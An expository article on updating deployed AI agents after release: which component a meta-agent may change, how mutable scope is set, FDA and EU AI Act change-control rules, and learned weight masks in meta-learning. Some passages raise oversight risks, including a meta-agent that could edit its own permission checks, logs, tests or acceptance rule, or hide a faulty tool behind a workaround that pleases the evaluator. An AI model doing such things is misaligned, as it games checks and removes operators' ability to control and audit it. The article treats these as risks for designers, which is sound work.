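# Choosing which parts of a deployed AI agent to update, and who controls the choice

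## The parts of an agent that can change, and who can choose among them

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Companies run agents that answer customers, repair software and analyse data. A developer trains the model, an operator builds it into a product, and users send it requests. After release, the operator can change many parts of the agent. In some systems, a second program, often another language model, chooses which part to change and makes the change. This choice affects what a repair costs, what else it may break and how easily the operator can undo it.

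### The anatomy of an agent

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into a language model and a harness. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent. It includes the instructions that the model receives with each request; memory, which stores information for later retrieval; skills, which are reusable guides to one kind of task, sometimes with scripts; tools, which are operations the model can call; and the control code, which assembles the text for each model call, runs the tools and stops the agent when the work is done.

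Researchers divide agents into parts in different ways. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) groups instructions and memory as "context". *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts permission boundaries and validators (automatic checks on the agent's work) as parts of the harness. Under that definition, a process with permission to edit the whole harness could also edit the limits on its own behaviour.

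The harness can matter as much as the weights. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, report that the same model fails differently in different harnesses, for example by quitting before it tests its work or by repeating a failed command. The amount of text the model processes per solved task can also differ tenfold between harnesses.

| Part | Work needed for a change | Requests that the change reaches | How to undo it |
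|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Edit one record | Those that retrieve the record | Restore the old record |
| Instructions | Edit a text | All | Restore the old text |
| Skills | Rewrite a guide and perhaps a script | Those of the kind that the skill covers | Restore the old files |
| Tools | Change and test code | Those that call the tool | Restore the old code |
| Control code | Change and test code on which the other parts depend | Usually all | Restore the old code, and any part that someone has since adapted to the new code |
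| Weights | Gather examples, train, test the new model | Potentially all, in ways that are hard to predict | Reload the old weights; removing a single lesson is much harder |

All of these are persistent updates, which means they still affect behaviour after the task that prompted them has ended. A correction that a user types into one conversation persists only if the agent stores it. Restoring an old version (a rollback) does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending emails or paying refunds.

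*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) ranks changes in a similar order, from the least permanent and least computing-intensive to the most, starting with a lesson stored in memory. But changes that take little computing can improve an agent only so far. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), edits to instructions are easy to read and leave the model's existing abilities alone, but they cannot overcome the limits of the underlying model. In the experiments in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), lessons added to instructions and memory mostly saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, and the growing text sometimes cancelled the remaining gains.

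### One agent with three faults

A hypothetical support agent for an online shop handles 1,000 requests in one week and fails 100 of them. In 60 of the failures, it retrieves a refund rule from memory that gives customers 30 days to return goods, although the shop has since cut the period to 14. In 30, a tool that books collections sends the courier the date with the day and month swapped. In the other 10, the model misreads the request, for instance by treating a question about an exchange as a demand for a refund.

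Replacing the memory record takes minutes and could fix all 60 refund failures, which would raise the week's successes from 900 to 960. The risk is limited to customers who bought before the change. They may still have 30 days, and a carelessly written new record would give them wrong answers where the old one gave them right ones. Fixing the tool's code could fix another 30 failures. It would also affect every other program that calls the tool, and any that already swaps the date to compensate would start to fail.

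The 10 misreadings are the failures best suited to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. But fine-tuning can affect all 990 requests that the agent would by then handle well. If it breaks more than 10 of them, about 1%, the agent ends up worse than before. Fine-tuning on all 100 failures at once would be a poor choice. The model might learn the 14-day rule while memory kept supplying the 30-day one. It might also learn to swap the day and month so that the faulty tool swapped them back, which would work only until someone repaired the tool.

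An operator who sees 100 failures has to work out how many have each cause. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weakness can begin in any of several parts or in the way they interact, and that changing the wrong part can make the agent worse. Date errors show how easy it is to choose the wrong part. The Auton framework uses a wrong date format as its example of a fault that a stored lesson can fix. The lesson works if the model writes the date, but has no effect if the tool rewrites the date after the model has finished, as it does in the shop.

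Shah and Kathrotia propose a test to distinguish harness faults from model limits. The harness is at fault if the model's reasoning contains the right answer, or the agent succeeds on at least one retry, and the run still fails because a tool rejected the output or the control code dropped information. If the tools run cleanly, the information stays intact and every retry fails, the system should leave the harness alone. This test sorts the date failures correctly but mistakes the refund failures for a limit of the model, because the tools run cleanly, the stale rule arrives intact and every retry fails. The refund failures are the largest group and the easiest to repair, but to identify the fault, somebody has to compare the record with the shop's current policy.

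Automated diagnosis has similar gaps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that language models do poorly when asked directly to find the earliest step whose error made a run fail. *Co-Harness* (2026) uses a model to assign each failed run one of six causes: ambiguous instructions, a faulty tool description, a missing skill, mismatched control code, memory overflow, or an error by the agent itself. The list has no entry for an outdated memory record.

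*Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives rules of thumb for matching faults to parts. It recommends a memory entry for missing facts of narrow scope, since this is usually the safest update and needs the fewest resources. It recommends a harness edit when failures cluster around the choice of tools or the wording of instructions. It recommends updating the weights only when failures persist across many customers, tasks and tool set-ups. These rules suit the support agent well, but the paper argues for them without testing them.

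### The case for updating after release

The refund rule was correct when the shop released its agent. *Position* (2026), a paper from Pennsylvania State University, Amazon and Duke University, starts from such later changes and argues that deployed systems need a deliberate process for improving themselves. Its main example is an agent that computes response times from a cloud platform's logs. When an update to the logging software renames a field, the agent starts to fail the next day. Retraining the model to fix such a local fault is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old abilities during new training. If the agent only stores a note about the failure, it has to work out the solution again each time. The paper's preferred repair is new code that reads the changed format, with a test to show that it works.

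*Position* gives three reasons for updating after release. Training data cannot cover every situation an agent will meet. Privacy rules may prevent a company from pooling its users' data to retrain a central model, but a local change to memory or tools can stay where the data are. (A stored note can also carry private data, so Yan and colleagues want systems to redact records before learning from them.) And an agent that reasons at length about the same obstacle on every request wastes computation working out the same solution.

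In an accompanying experiment, a meta-agent, a process that changes the agent doing the work, studied 50 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and wrote tools and notes for the task agent. The task agent then attempted 50 other tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as its model, it completed 32, compared with 16 without the additions and 23 with a rival method that stores workflows from past runs. The additions raised the number from 28 to 41 with Gemini 3 Flash, and from 43 to 45 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one more than with the rival method.

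Haiku's gain is too large to be due to chance, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's. Both sets of tasks came from the same benchmark, so the test measured whether lessons carry over to similar work, not whether an agent keeps up with a changing world. The meta-agent also ran on Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than Haiku, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Larger meta-agents produced better results, and Sonnet gained only two tasks when it worked on itself, though it also had less room to improve.

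*Position* considers the alternative that operators keep training the weights, and objects that such changes are hard to audit and tend to cause forgetting. That may be right, but the experiment does not settle this because none of the methods in the main comparison updated weights.

### The update loop

Systems that update agents go through roughly the same steps, whoever or whatever carries them out. For the refund failures they would look like this:

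1. *Collect experience.* The operator's software records requests, actions, tool results and signs of failure, such as a customer who writes again about the same refund.
2. *Pick a target.* The selector, which is whatever makes this choice, settles on the memory record that holds the refund rule. The record is now the update target.
3. *Propose a change.* A person or a meta-agent writes a new record.
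4. *Test it.* An evaluator, here a program that scores answers, compares the agent's performance with the old and the new record, both on refund requests and on requests that it already handled well.
5. *Accept or reject it.* An acceptance rule sets the condition for keeping the change, for example that refund answers improve and no other kind gets worse.
6. *Deploy it.* The new record goes live, and the operator keeps the old one in case of a rollback.

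*Position* writes steps 3 to 6 as a short formula. If *A*ₜ is the current agent, Δₜ the proposed change and *c*ₜ the verdict (1 to accept, 0 to reject), then

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₜ ⊕ (*c*ₜ · Δₜ),

where ⊕ means "with this change applied". A rejected change leaves the agent as it was. Deployment can also take other forms. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems that save each accepted version in an archive, from which later rounds can branch, and others that send each request to the version best suited to it.

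The steps depend on one another. In a case from Zhou and colleagues, an agent's searches keep failing, and its logs do not record what it sent to the search tool, so it first edits its own logging code. From the next round of logs, it finds that it is using a date format the tool does not accept, and it fixes the format. The logging code was a sensible target, but editing it did not raise the score, so an acceptance rule that keeps only changes with an immediate gain would have rejected the edit.

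### Who picks the target

In most companies, a person chooses which parts of the agent to update. Yan and colleagues describe the usual cycle for large deployments: engineers inspect records of the agent's work, write new tests, edit instructions or tool descriptions, perhaps retrain the model, and release the result. One advantage is that an engineer who reads complaints about refunds can talk to the people who set the refund policy. The drawback is that the process is slow, and an agent may handle thousands or millions of interactions between cycles.

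A fixed rule determines in advance which parts can change, so no person has to choose in each round. A-MEM, a memory system that Zhou and colleagues cover, turns new interactions into notes and revises the links between old ones, but changes nothing else. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps the weights and the evaluator fixed and allows changes only to the harness. Other designs update the parts on a schedule. Shah and Kathrotia update one module of the harness at a time and then merge the results, and an operator could similarly alternate harness edits with rounds of fine-tuning. A schedule is easy to predict and audit, but it doesn't adjust to what has gone wrong. If the weights are next, the model will be trained on refund failures even while the stale refund rule is still in memory.

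With a prompted meta-agent, the selector is a language model that receives the evidence and a written brief. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) includes a brief in which the agent is "free to reshape the harness however you see fit" by adding or removing skills, tools, instructions, memory or anything else of its own design. However, only edits inside one folder count, and the new harness must pass a basic check that it runs. Within such limits, the model's habits influence what it changes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, the meta-agent's first move was usually to add rules to the instructions and memory. A meta-agent with that habit could easily give the support agent a reminder about date formats and leave the faulty tool unchanged.

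A selector could learn from experience instead of relying on habit, by making choices, observing which ones help, and learning to prefer those. *Harness-R1* (2026) comes close to this. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to train a model that edits harnesses after failures. Average success on three benchmarks rose from 44.3% to 53.6%, and from 59.2% to 64.2% when the task agent had already been fine-tuned. But the editor was trained only on harness edits, so it never had to decide whether a failure called for new weights. Yan and colleagues propose a "control plane" that would estimate the benefit of changing the weights, harness, memory or tools, of rolling back, and of doing nothing, then take the best option. They have built only the branch that updates weights.

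The remaining possibility is an agent that can rewrite its own selector, as in Hyperagents, where the meta-agent can also be edited. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a test for such systems, which is whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. By that test, the regimes are hard to separate. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses*, the agent edits the same harness that will run its next editing session, so a new instruction about customer dates could also affect what it chooses to edit next.

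One system can therefore combine several regimes. In *Self-Harness*, the designers chose to update the harness rather than the weights, and a model then chooses what to edit within it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the term "self-evolving" for agents that decide when to change and what to modify without human approval at each step. An agent can meet that definition while people still set its mutable scope (the set of parts open to change) and its acceptance rule.

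### Five decisions, and how few systems revise them

The choice of target is one of several decisions that an operator can keep or hand over. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, list five:

- *What to evolve:* the model, the harness, the organisation of a group of agents, or the tasks and rewards that they learn from.
- *When to evolve:* after failures, for example, or when progress stalls or the mix of requests shifts.
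- *How to evolve:* by training the model, revising the harness or generating new structures.
- *Where to evolve:* in which field of work, and whether in a sealed test environment, a simulation or the real world.
- *How to evaluate:* by performance, novelty, safety or robustness.

For the support agent, a person might fix the last two decisions so that every change goes through a safety test in a copy of the shop's systems. A meta-agent could then make the other three decisions.

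Zong and colleagues study co-evolution, in which at least two parts of a system adapt and each keeps changing the pressure on the other. An attacker and a defender that train against each other are an example. Their survey arranges such systems in three stages. In Stage 1 agents adapt to one another, and in Stage 2 their environment adapts as well. In both, people design the evolution mechanism, which is the procedure that settles the five decisions. In Stage 3 the system revises that mechanism too. If *S* is the system, Ω the mechanism, τ the record of what has happened and Γ the process of revision, each round runs

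Ωₜ₊₁ = Γₜ(*S*ₜ, Ωₜ, τₜ), and then *S*ₜ₊₁ = Ωₜ₊₁(*S*ₜ, τₜ).

The system first rewrites the procedure and then uses the new procedure to change itself.

Zong and colleagues acknowledge that "only limited work currently meets our definition of Stage 3". They describe one system that goes beyond the precursors, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which task agents and their evaluators evolve together while a meta-agent uses feedback from both to guide later changes. SIA uses feedback from its runs to choose between harness and weight updates, but they class it and Hyperagents as precursors because each improves a single agent with no evolving partner. The scarcity is thus partly due to their strict definition. But Gao and colleagues, who don't require an evolving partner, also call fully autonomous evolution "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm".

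## Agreeing before release which parts may change

An agent that picks its own updates still works within a mutable scope that somebody else set. The developer or operator usually sets it before release by letting the meta-agent write to some files and not others. Even in Hyperagents, where the meta-agent itself can be edited, some parts stay fixed. Requiring someone to approve each change while the agent is running is a separate decision.

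### Narrow and wide scopes

For the shop's support agent, a narrow scope might contain only the memory records on shop policy. The operator could read each edit in a minute, test it with the same set of policy questions, and undo it by restoring one record. The meta-agent could fix the 60 refund failures but not the 30 date failures, because it could not change the courier tool. A scope that leaves out the faulty part also encourages workarounds in the parts it includes. If the evaluator rewards successful bookings, the meta-agent might hide the fault by adding a note that tells the model to swap the day and month, the same workaround that fine-tuning could teach.

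A wide scope lets the meta-agent fix a fault where it occurs, but it makes testing harder. If all six parts of the agent can change, there are 63 possible combinations of changed parts, and testing each part alone covers only six of them. A wide scope may also let the meta-agent change the agent's permission checks and logs.

An operator can also let the meta-agent change many parts but limit what it may do to each. For example, the operator might let it replace policy records only with text from the shop's published terms, or let it edit the courier tool's date code but not the code that issues refunds. Such limits take work to write, so it helps to know which parts need them most.

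### Layers that differ in visibility and reversibility

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a persistent agent into five layers. Three concern the weights: pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities; post-training alignment, which sets its defaults and what it refuses to do; and later changes that the agent's own behaviour contributes to. The other two are memory and the "self-narrative", a stored text that describes the agent's character and role. The scheme has no layer for tools or control code, which is a serious gap for anyone setting the scope of a meta-agent that edits software.

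A reviewer can compare two versions of the self-narrative and see exactly what changed. The reviewer can also read a memory record, but can't tell from it how strongly the record will influence later decisions. Reading the weights is little help, so the reviewer has to test behaviour. Changes get harder to reverse as they spread between layers. A new self-description affects what the agent notices and stores, and the stored material may later become training data. The longer an operator waits, the less a rollback of the original edit achieves, which Tallam calls the ratchet problem.

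To compare layers, Tallam gives each a "governance load"

*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05),

where *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* how easily someone can reverse a change and *o* how easily someone can observe it. The values run from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 prevents division by numbers close to zero.

| Layer | *μ* | *c* | *r* | *o* | Load *g* |
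|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Later weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-narrative changes most often and has the lowest load, because it is easy to read and restore. But the numbers are Tallam's illustrations, not measurements, and the ranking depends on them. An operator who saves the old weights before each training run could reasonably set their reversibility at 0.90 instead of 0.10. The load would then fall from 0.90 to 0.10, well below memory's. (Reloading the weights would still leave behind anything the agent stored in memory while it ran on the new ones.)

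Tallam concludes from this framework that review must reach the deepest layer that changes and run at that layer's pace. The requirement on depth is sound, since checking the instructions cannot reveal a change in memory. The requirement on pace is too weak if taken literally, because an agent that stores memories every hour and retrains every month would get only a monthly review, although its memory would have changed hundreds of times in between. Each open layer needs review at its own pace, and an operator who cannot keep up with hourly changes to memory has a reason to keep memory closed or restrict what goes into it.

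Tallam also recommends comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline at regular intervals, and warns that a series of small edits, each defensible, can add up to behaviour nobody approved.

### Two tests of an incomplete rollback

In the first of two experiments, Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's self-description restores its behaviour. The original description told GPT-4.1 mini to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited description told it to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. Under the edited description, the agent received five messages from users who wanted fast answers, and decided what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

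The agent answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a customer's system. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly each answer showed the decisive style, from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 with the original text and no memory, and 7.0 with the edited text, with or without memory. After the rollback it was 5.4, so the share of the shift that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

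This is a small test with one family of models, and it lacks a comparison with an agent that kept its original self-description. One of the stored messages asked the agent to remember that the team valued speed over completeness, and an agent with the original self-description might have stored and obeyed that request too. The result shows that memory can keep an agent's behaviour away from its baseline after someone restores its instructions, but not that the edited instructions caused the shift.

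The second experiment used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks, the same four conditions and three runs of each, giving 240 responses. The memory was now a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam measured how far each response was in meaning from the response with the original text and no memory, instead of using a judge. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance was 0.153 with the edited text alone, 0.196 with the edited text and memory, and 0.149 after the rollback. For Haiku, the distances were 0.130, 0.184 and 0.145. On average, about 78% of the distance remained after the rollback for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Haiku.

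Tallam acknowledges that these results do not establish memory as the cause, since no condition both restored the text and cleared the memory. Adding 50 unrelated items to a model's input may change its answers regardless of the self-description. The pilot also compared each baseline response only with itself, so it does not show how much two answers to the same prompt differ by chance. A planned study of 2,700 responses will add a cleared-memory condition and one with filler text. Until its results are available, the first experiment is the better evidence. That experiment supports a modest recommendation that a rollback plan for instructions also say what happens to the memories gathered under them.

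### Limits on the result of a change

A list of open parts does not say what the parts may become. The shop's refund record may be open to editing, but a new record that promises 300 days for returns would still be unacceptable. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that improve after deployment, set limits on the resulting state instead. They describe a robot's state *s* by its control policy, perception, memory, workflow and body, where the body includes calibration and the condition of sensors and motors. In slightly simplified notation, the aim is to choose updates that maximise

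E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( *U*ₜ − *aD*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) − *bR*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ) ], subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *S* for every *t*.

*U* is the useful work the robot does between two updates, and γ gives less weight to later rounds. *D* is the penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify, *R* is the penalty for losing old abilities, and *a* and *b* set the weights of these penalties. E is the expected value.

*S* is the admissible region, the set of states the robot may enter. Enough useful work can outweigh *D* and *R*, but it cannot make up for leaving *S*. The robot must not adopt an update that takes it outside *S*, even if the update would let it carry twice as many boxes.

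Such a limit works only if there is a way to check whether a proposed state is inside the region. Nguyen and colleagues do this under human oversight with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the updated robot would do. The simulator can be wrong, so the guarantee is only as reliable as its predictions. The formula also places no direct limit on the update procedure, which has its own settings and can change more slowly. If a selector can rewrite itself, the check on *S* would therefore have to be kept where the selector cannot edit it.

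Nguyen and colleagues find that changes to robots after deployment increasingly go into small, reversible modules instead of the main model's weights. This makes it easier to limit the scope of a change, since an engineer can remove one module and leave the rest of the robot as it was. They also find that verifying changes is moving from people to world models. None of the systems they cover explicitly enforces a rule that safety-critical abilities must never decline, and the safeguards mostly ignore changes to the robot's body.

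### Plans for changing medical devices in the United States

For medical devices, an agreement about future changes can have legal force. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many devices before sale, and a maker normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new submission.

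The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for a device that uses AI. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, and the FDA's 2025 version keeps the same three-part structure. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is. The 2024 text describes the parts as follows:

- *Description of modifications.* The maker lists each planned change and the reason for it, how often it will happen, whether software will make it automatically, and whether it will reach every device or only some sites.
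- *Modification protocol.* The maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance. If a change fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the change does not go ahead.
- *Impact assessment.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

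The FDA recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting the same type of input from a new source, and improving performance for a subgroup of the device's existing patients. The device must keep its intended use. Changes too minor to need a new submission don't belong in the plan, and the maker can handle them under its ordinary quality procedures.

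One hypothetical device in the guidance warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the device detects, stays within a set margin of the original. After retraining, the maker finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. Marketing the device for that purpose would require a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That also requires a new submission, even though the plan included the change itself.

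The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes and suggests that makers set boundaries on them. It also recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original device. Testing against the original guards against the slow drift that Tallam describes. If updates were compared only with the previous version, and each could lose one percentage point of sensitivity, ten updates could lose ten points without failing a test. The plan itself is hard to change because the FDA expects most revisions to need a new submission.

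### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and some medical devices. Before release, the provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. Providers of job-screening software carry out this assessment themselves, so no outside body has to review their plans for later changes, whereas the FDA reviews such plans.

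Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if the system stays with its current user.

Article 43(4) also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence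 the system's future inputs. For instance, job-screening software that learned from its own past rankings could rank applicants lower because they resemble people it rejected earlier.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, left these three provisions unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the new dates as late 2027 or 2028, so providers do not have to comply yet. The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit some duties, including those in Article 15, for products whose own safety laws offer at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

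It remains unclear how much a change must affect compliance to count as substantial. Schnurr describes a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer feeds it attendance records and starts using it to choose employees for promotion, the change is probably substantial unless the original assessment covered it. Other changes are harder to judge, such as lowering the score needed for the shortlist, replacing the underlying model with a newer one, or retraining on the latest year of applications, which may shift accuracy between demographic groups. A provider can avoid some of these questions by describing a wide range of changes in the original assessment. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

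Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help with documentation, information about known failures and technical access.

### A meta-agent that may edit any part

Neither the FDA guidance nor the EU provisions discuss a meta-agent that can freely choose what to edit, so the following is an inference from their wording. Suppose such a meta-agent maintains a hospital agent that reads patients' vital signs and warns nurses when someone deteriorates. Suppose also that the hospital agent is a regulated device in the United States and a high-risk system in the EU.

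| Change by the meta-agent | Could the maker describe it before release? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model on new data of the same kind | Yes, with rules for the data, tests and pass marks |
| Accept data from a new make of monitor | Yes, with minimum specifications for the monitor |
| Update a memory record from a named source, such as the hospital's list of wards | Yes, with the source, the format and a test |
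| Store a lesson in its own words, or reword the instructions | In part: the permitted subject and the tests, but not the text |
| Write a new tool | Only if the plan already says what the tool will do |
| Start recommending drug doses | No, because the agent would have a new purpose |
| Change the tests or the acceptance rule | No, because that would alter the agreement itself |

Free-text edits are the hardest changes to fit under these rules. A plan that allowed any new instruction that passed the tests would specify the tests but not the changes, so it is unlikely to be specific enough for the FDA. The EU wording may leave slightly more room, since rewritten instructions could count as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". But Recital 128 also lists a change of software architecture among those that may affect compliance, so the case for allowing a meta-agent to rewrite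 its control code would be weak.

Nobody can describe the new weights before retraining either, but retraining for an existing task has a known purpose, and the maker can choose data and tests to match. A new instruction might add a task that none of the tests cover. If the plan allowed the meta-agent only to reword warnings, and required a test of whether nurses still understood them, the instruction edit would be about as predictable as the retraining. Authorisation should depend on whether tests chosen in advance can catch the ways a change might go wrong. By that standard, some changes to the weights are easier to authorise than edits to a text file, even though the text is far easier to read and restore.

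Letting the meta-agent choose which part to change is less of an obstacle. A plan could list five kinds of change and let it pick among them, since all five would be in the plan. The maker would still have to assess how the changes interact, and may also have to assess their effects on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update to the first could make the second less reliable, even though nobody had changed the second or substantially modified either.

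In the EU, the scope may also determine who is responsible for an unplanned change. If the hospital gave the meta-agent access to parts the maker had locked, and the meta-agent then made a substantial modification, the hospital would probably become the provider. If the maker had left those parts open, responsibility would more plausibly stay with the maker. Responsibility is less clear when an agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. Schnurr thinks the Act fits such cases poorly, because its rule on new purposes assumes someone deliberately chose how to use the system.

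## Learning which weights to change

If the mutable scope includes the weights, there is still a choice of which weights to change. A model may have billions of them, and an update need not change them all. *Learning where to learn* (von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studied an early, precise version of this problem in small image classifiers. It used a learning process to find which weights should change when a new task arrives.

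### The inner update and the outer objective

A network learns by reducing a loss, which measures its error. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction. If a network starts a task with weights φ₀ = θ, each step is

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − α ∇*L*ᵢₙ(φₖ),

where α is the step size and *L*ᵢₙ is the loss on the task's practice examples. This is the inner update. After *n* steps, fresh examples from the same task give another loss, *L*ₒᵤₜ. The outer objective is to make *L*ₒᵤₜ small on average over many tasks. Improving the way a network learns by practising on many tasks is a form of meta-learning.

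An earlier method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), uses the outer objective to find a good starting point θ. Von Oswald and colleagues added a mask *g*, a list with a one or a zero for each weight:

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − α (*g* ∘ ∇*L*ᵢₙ(φₖ)),

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A weight with a one learns, and a weight with a zero keeps its starting value. Each entry depends on an adjustable score *m*: the entry is one if the score is zero or more, and otherwise zero.

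Training the scores is awkward because a small change in a score usually leaves its switch where it was, so the outer loss has no useful slope. The method therefore treats the switch as if it were a straight line, and ignores second derivatives to save computation. This gives the rule

*m* ← *m* + αγ E[ ∇*L*ₒᵤₜ(φₙ) ∘ Σₖ ∇*L*ᵢₙ(φₖ) ],

where γ is the step size for the scores and E is the average over tasks. A weight's score rises when its practice gradient and its test gradient have the same sign, because practice then moves the weight in a direction that also helps on fresh examples. When the signs differ, the score falls.

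### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, which both start at 0. In each task the true value of *w*₁ is +1 or −1, and the practice data pull it toward that value. The true value of *w*₂ is always 0, but the practice data pull it toward noise, which is also +1 or −1. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 1, so one step takes a weight all the way to its practice value. If both practice values are +1, the results are:

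| Weights updated | Weights after one step | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Only *w*₂ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Only *w*₁ | (1, 0) | 0 |

A mask helps here, but a better starting point would not, because a network that updates both weights reaches the practice values from anywhere with a step of size 1. With both switches open, the practice gradients are (−1, −1) and the test gradients after the step are (0, 1). Multiplying them weight by weight gives (0, −1), so the score of *w*₂ falls until its switch closes. With both switches closed, the test gradients are (−1, 0) and the products are (1, 0), so the score of *w*₁ rises until its switch opens. The products are the same for every combination of signs, so they don't cancel when the rule averages over tasks. Whether both switches start open or both start closed, the rule ends up updating only *w*₁.

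### Results with learned masks

In the main experiment, a network had to distinguish five new kinds of object after seeing five pictures of each. MAML, which updates every weight, reached 63.2% accuracy, and the masked version reached 67.0% while freezing about 75% of the weights. With one picture of each kind, the mask raised accuracy from 48.1% to 50.4%. It froze the early layers most, although nothing in the objective rewarded freezing.

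Fixed rules did almost as well as the learned mask. BOIL, a method that freezes the final layer and updates the rest, had already reached 66.5% on the five-picture task. In a larger network, the mask scored 70.0%, the same as a rule that updates only the final layer, while a variant that learned a separate step size, possibly zero, for each weight reached 73.0%. The paper reports that learned masks consistently beat hand-picked ones on unfamiliar kinds of image, but its figures are mixed. With five pictures, the basic mask beat BOIL on cars (52.6% against 50.6%) and narrowly lost on birds (60.6% against 60.9%).

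The continual-learning experiments trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each of which rotated the digits or scrambled their pixels in a new way. The comparison method, La-MAML, learns a step size for each weight and rehearses some stored examples. Replacing the step sizes with a mask raised final accuracy from 77.4% to 77.8% on rotations, from 74.3% to 76.9% on scrambled digits, and from 48.5% to 50.8% on a longer series of scrambled digits. On both scrambled series, though, the masked network forgot slightly more, so its higher accuracy came from learning each task better initially. The pattern of freezing also reversed, with the most freezing near the output. In larger networks, where tasks interfere less, the freezing eventually disappeared.

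### When the right weights depend on the task

A small change to the two-weight example shows the limits of a single mask. Suppose that in half of the tasks *w*₁ carries the signal and *w*₂ the noise, and in the other half they swap roles. Every fixed mask then has an average test loss of 0.5. A selector that could tell the two kinds of task apart would have a loss of 0.

A year before the mask paper, *Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati et al., 2020) described a selector that responds to the input. One network looks at each image and turns down some of the signals inside a second network that makes the prediction. A weight that receives no signal has a gradient of zero, so the gating also controls which weights learn. After meta-training, the system learned 600 handwritten characters in sequence, from 15 examples of each. It then recognised 63.8% of new examples, compared with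 18.2% for the earlier method, OML. Not all of this gain comes from choosing weights. OML rose to 44.2% when it updated only its final layer, and gating also reduces interference between tasks during prediction.

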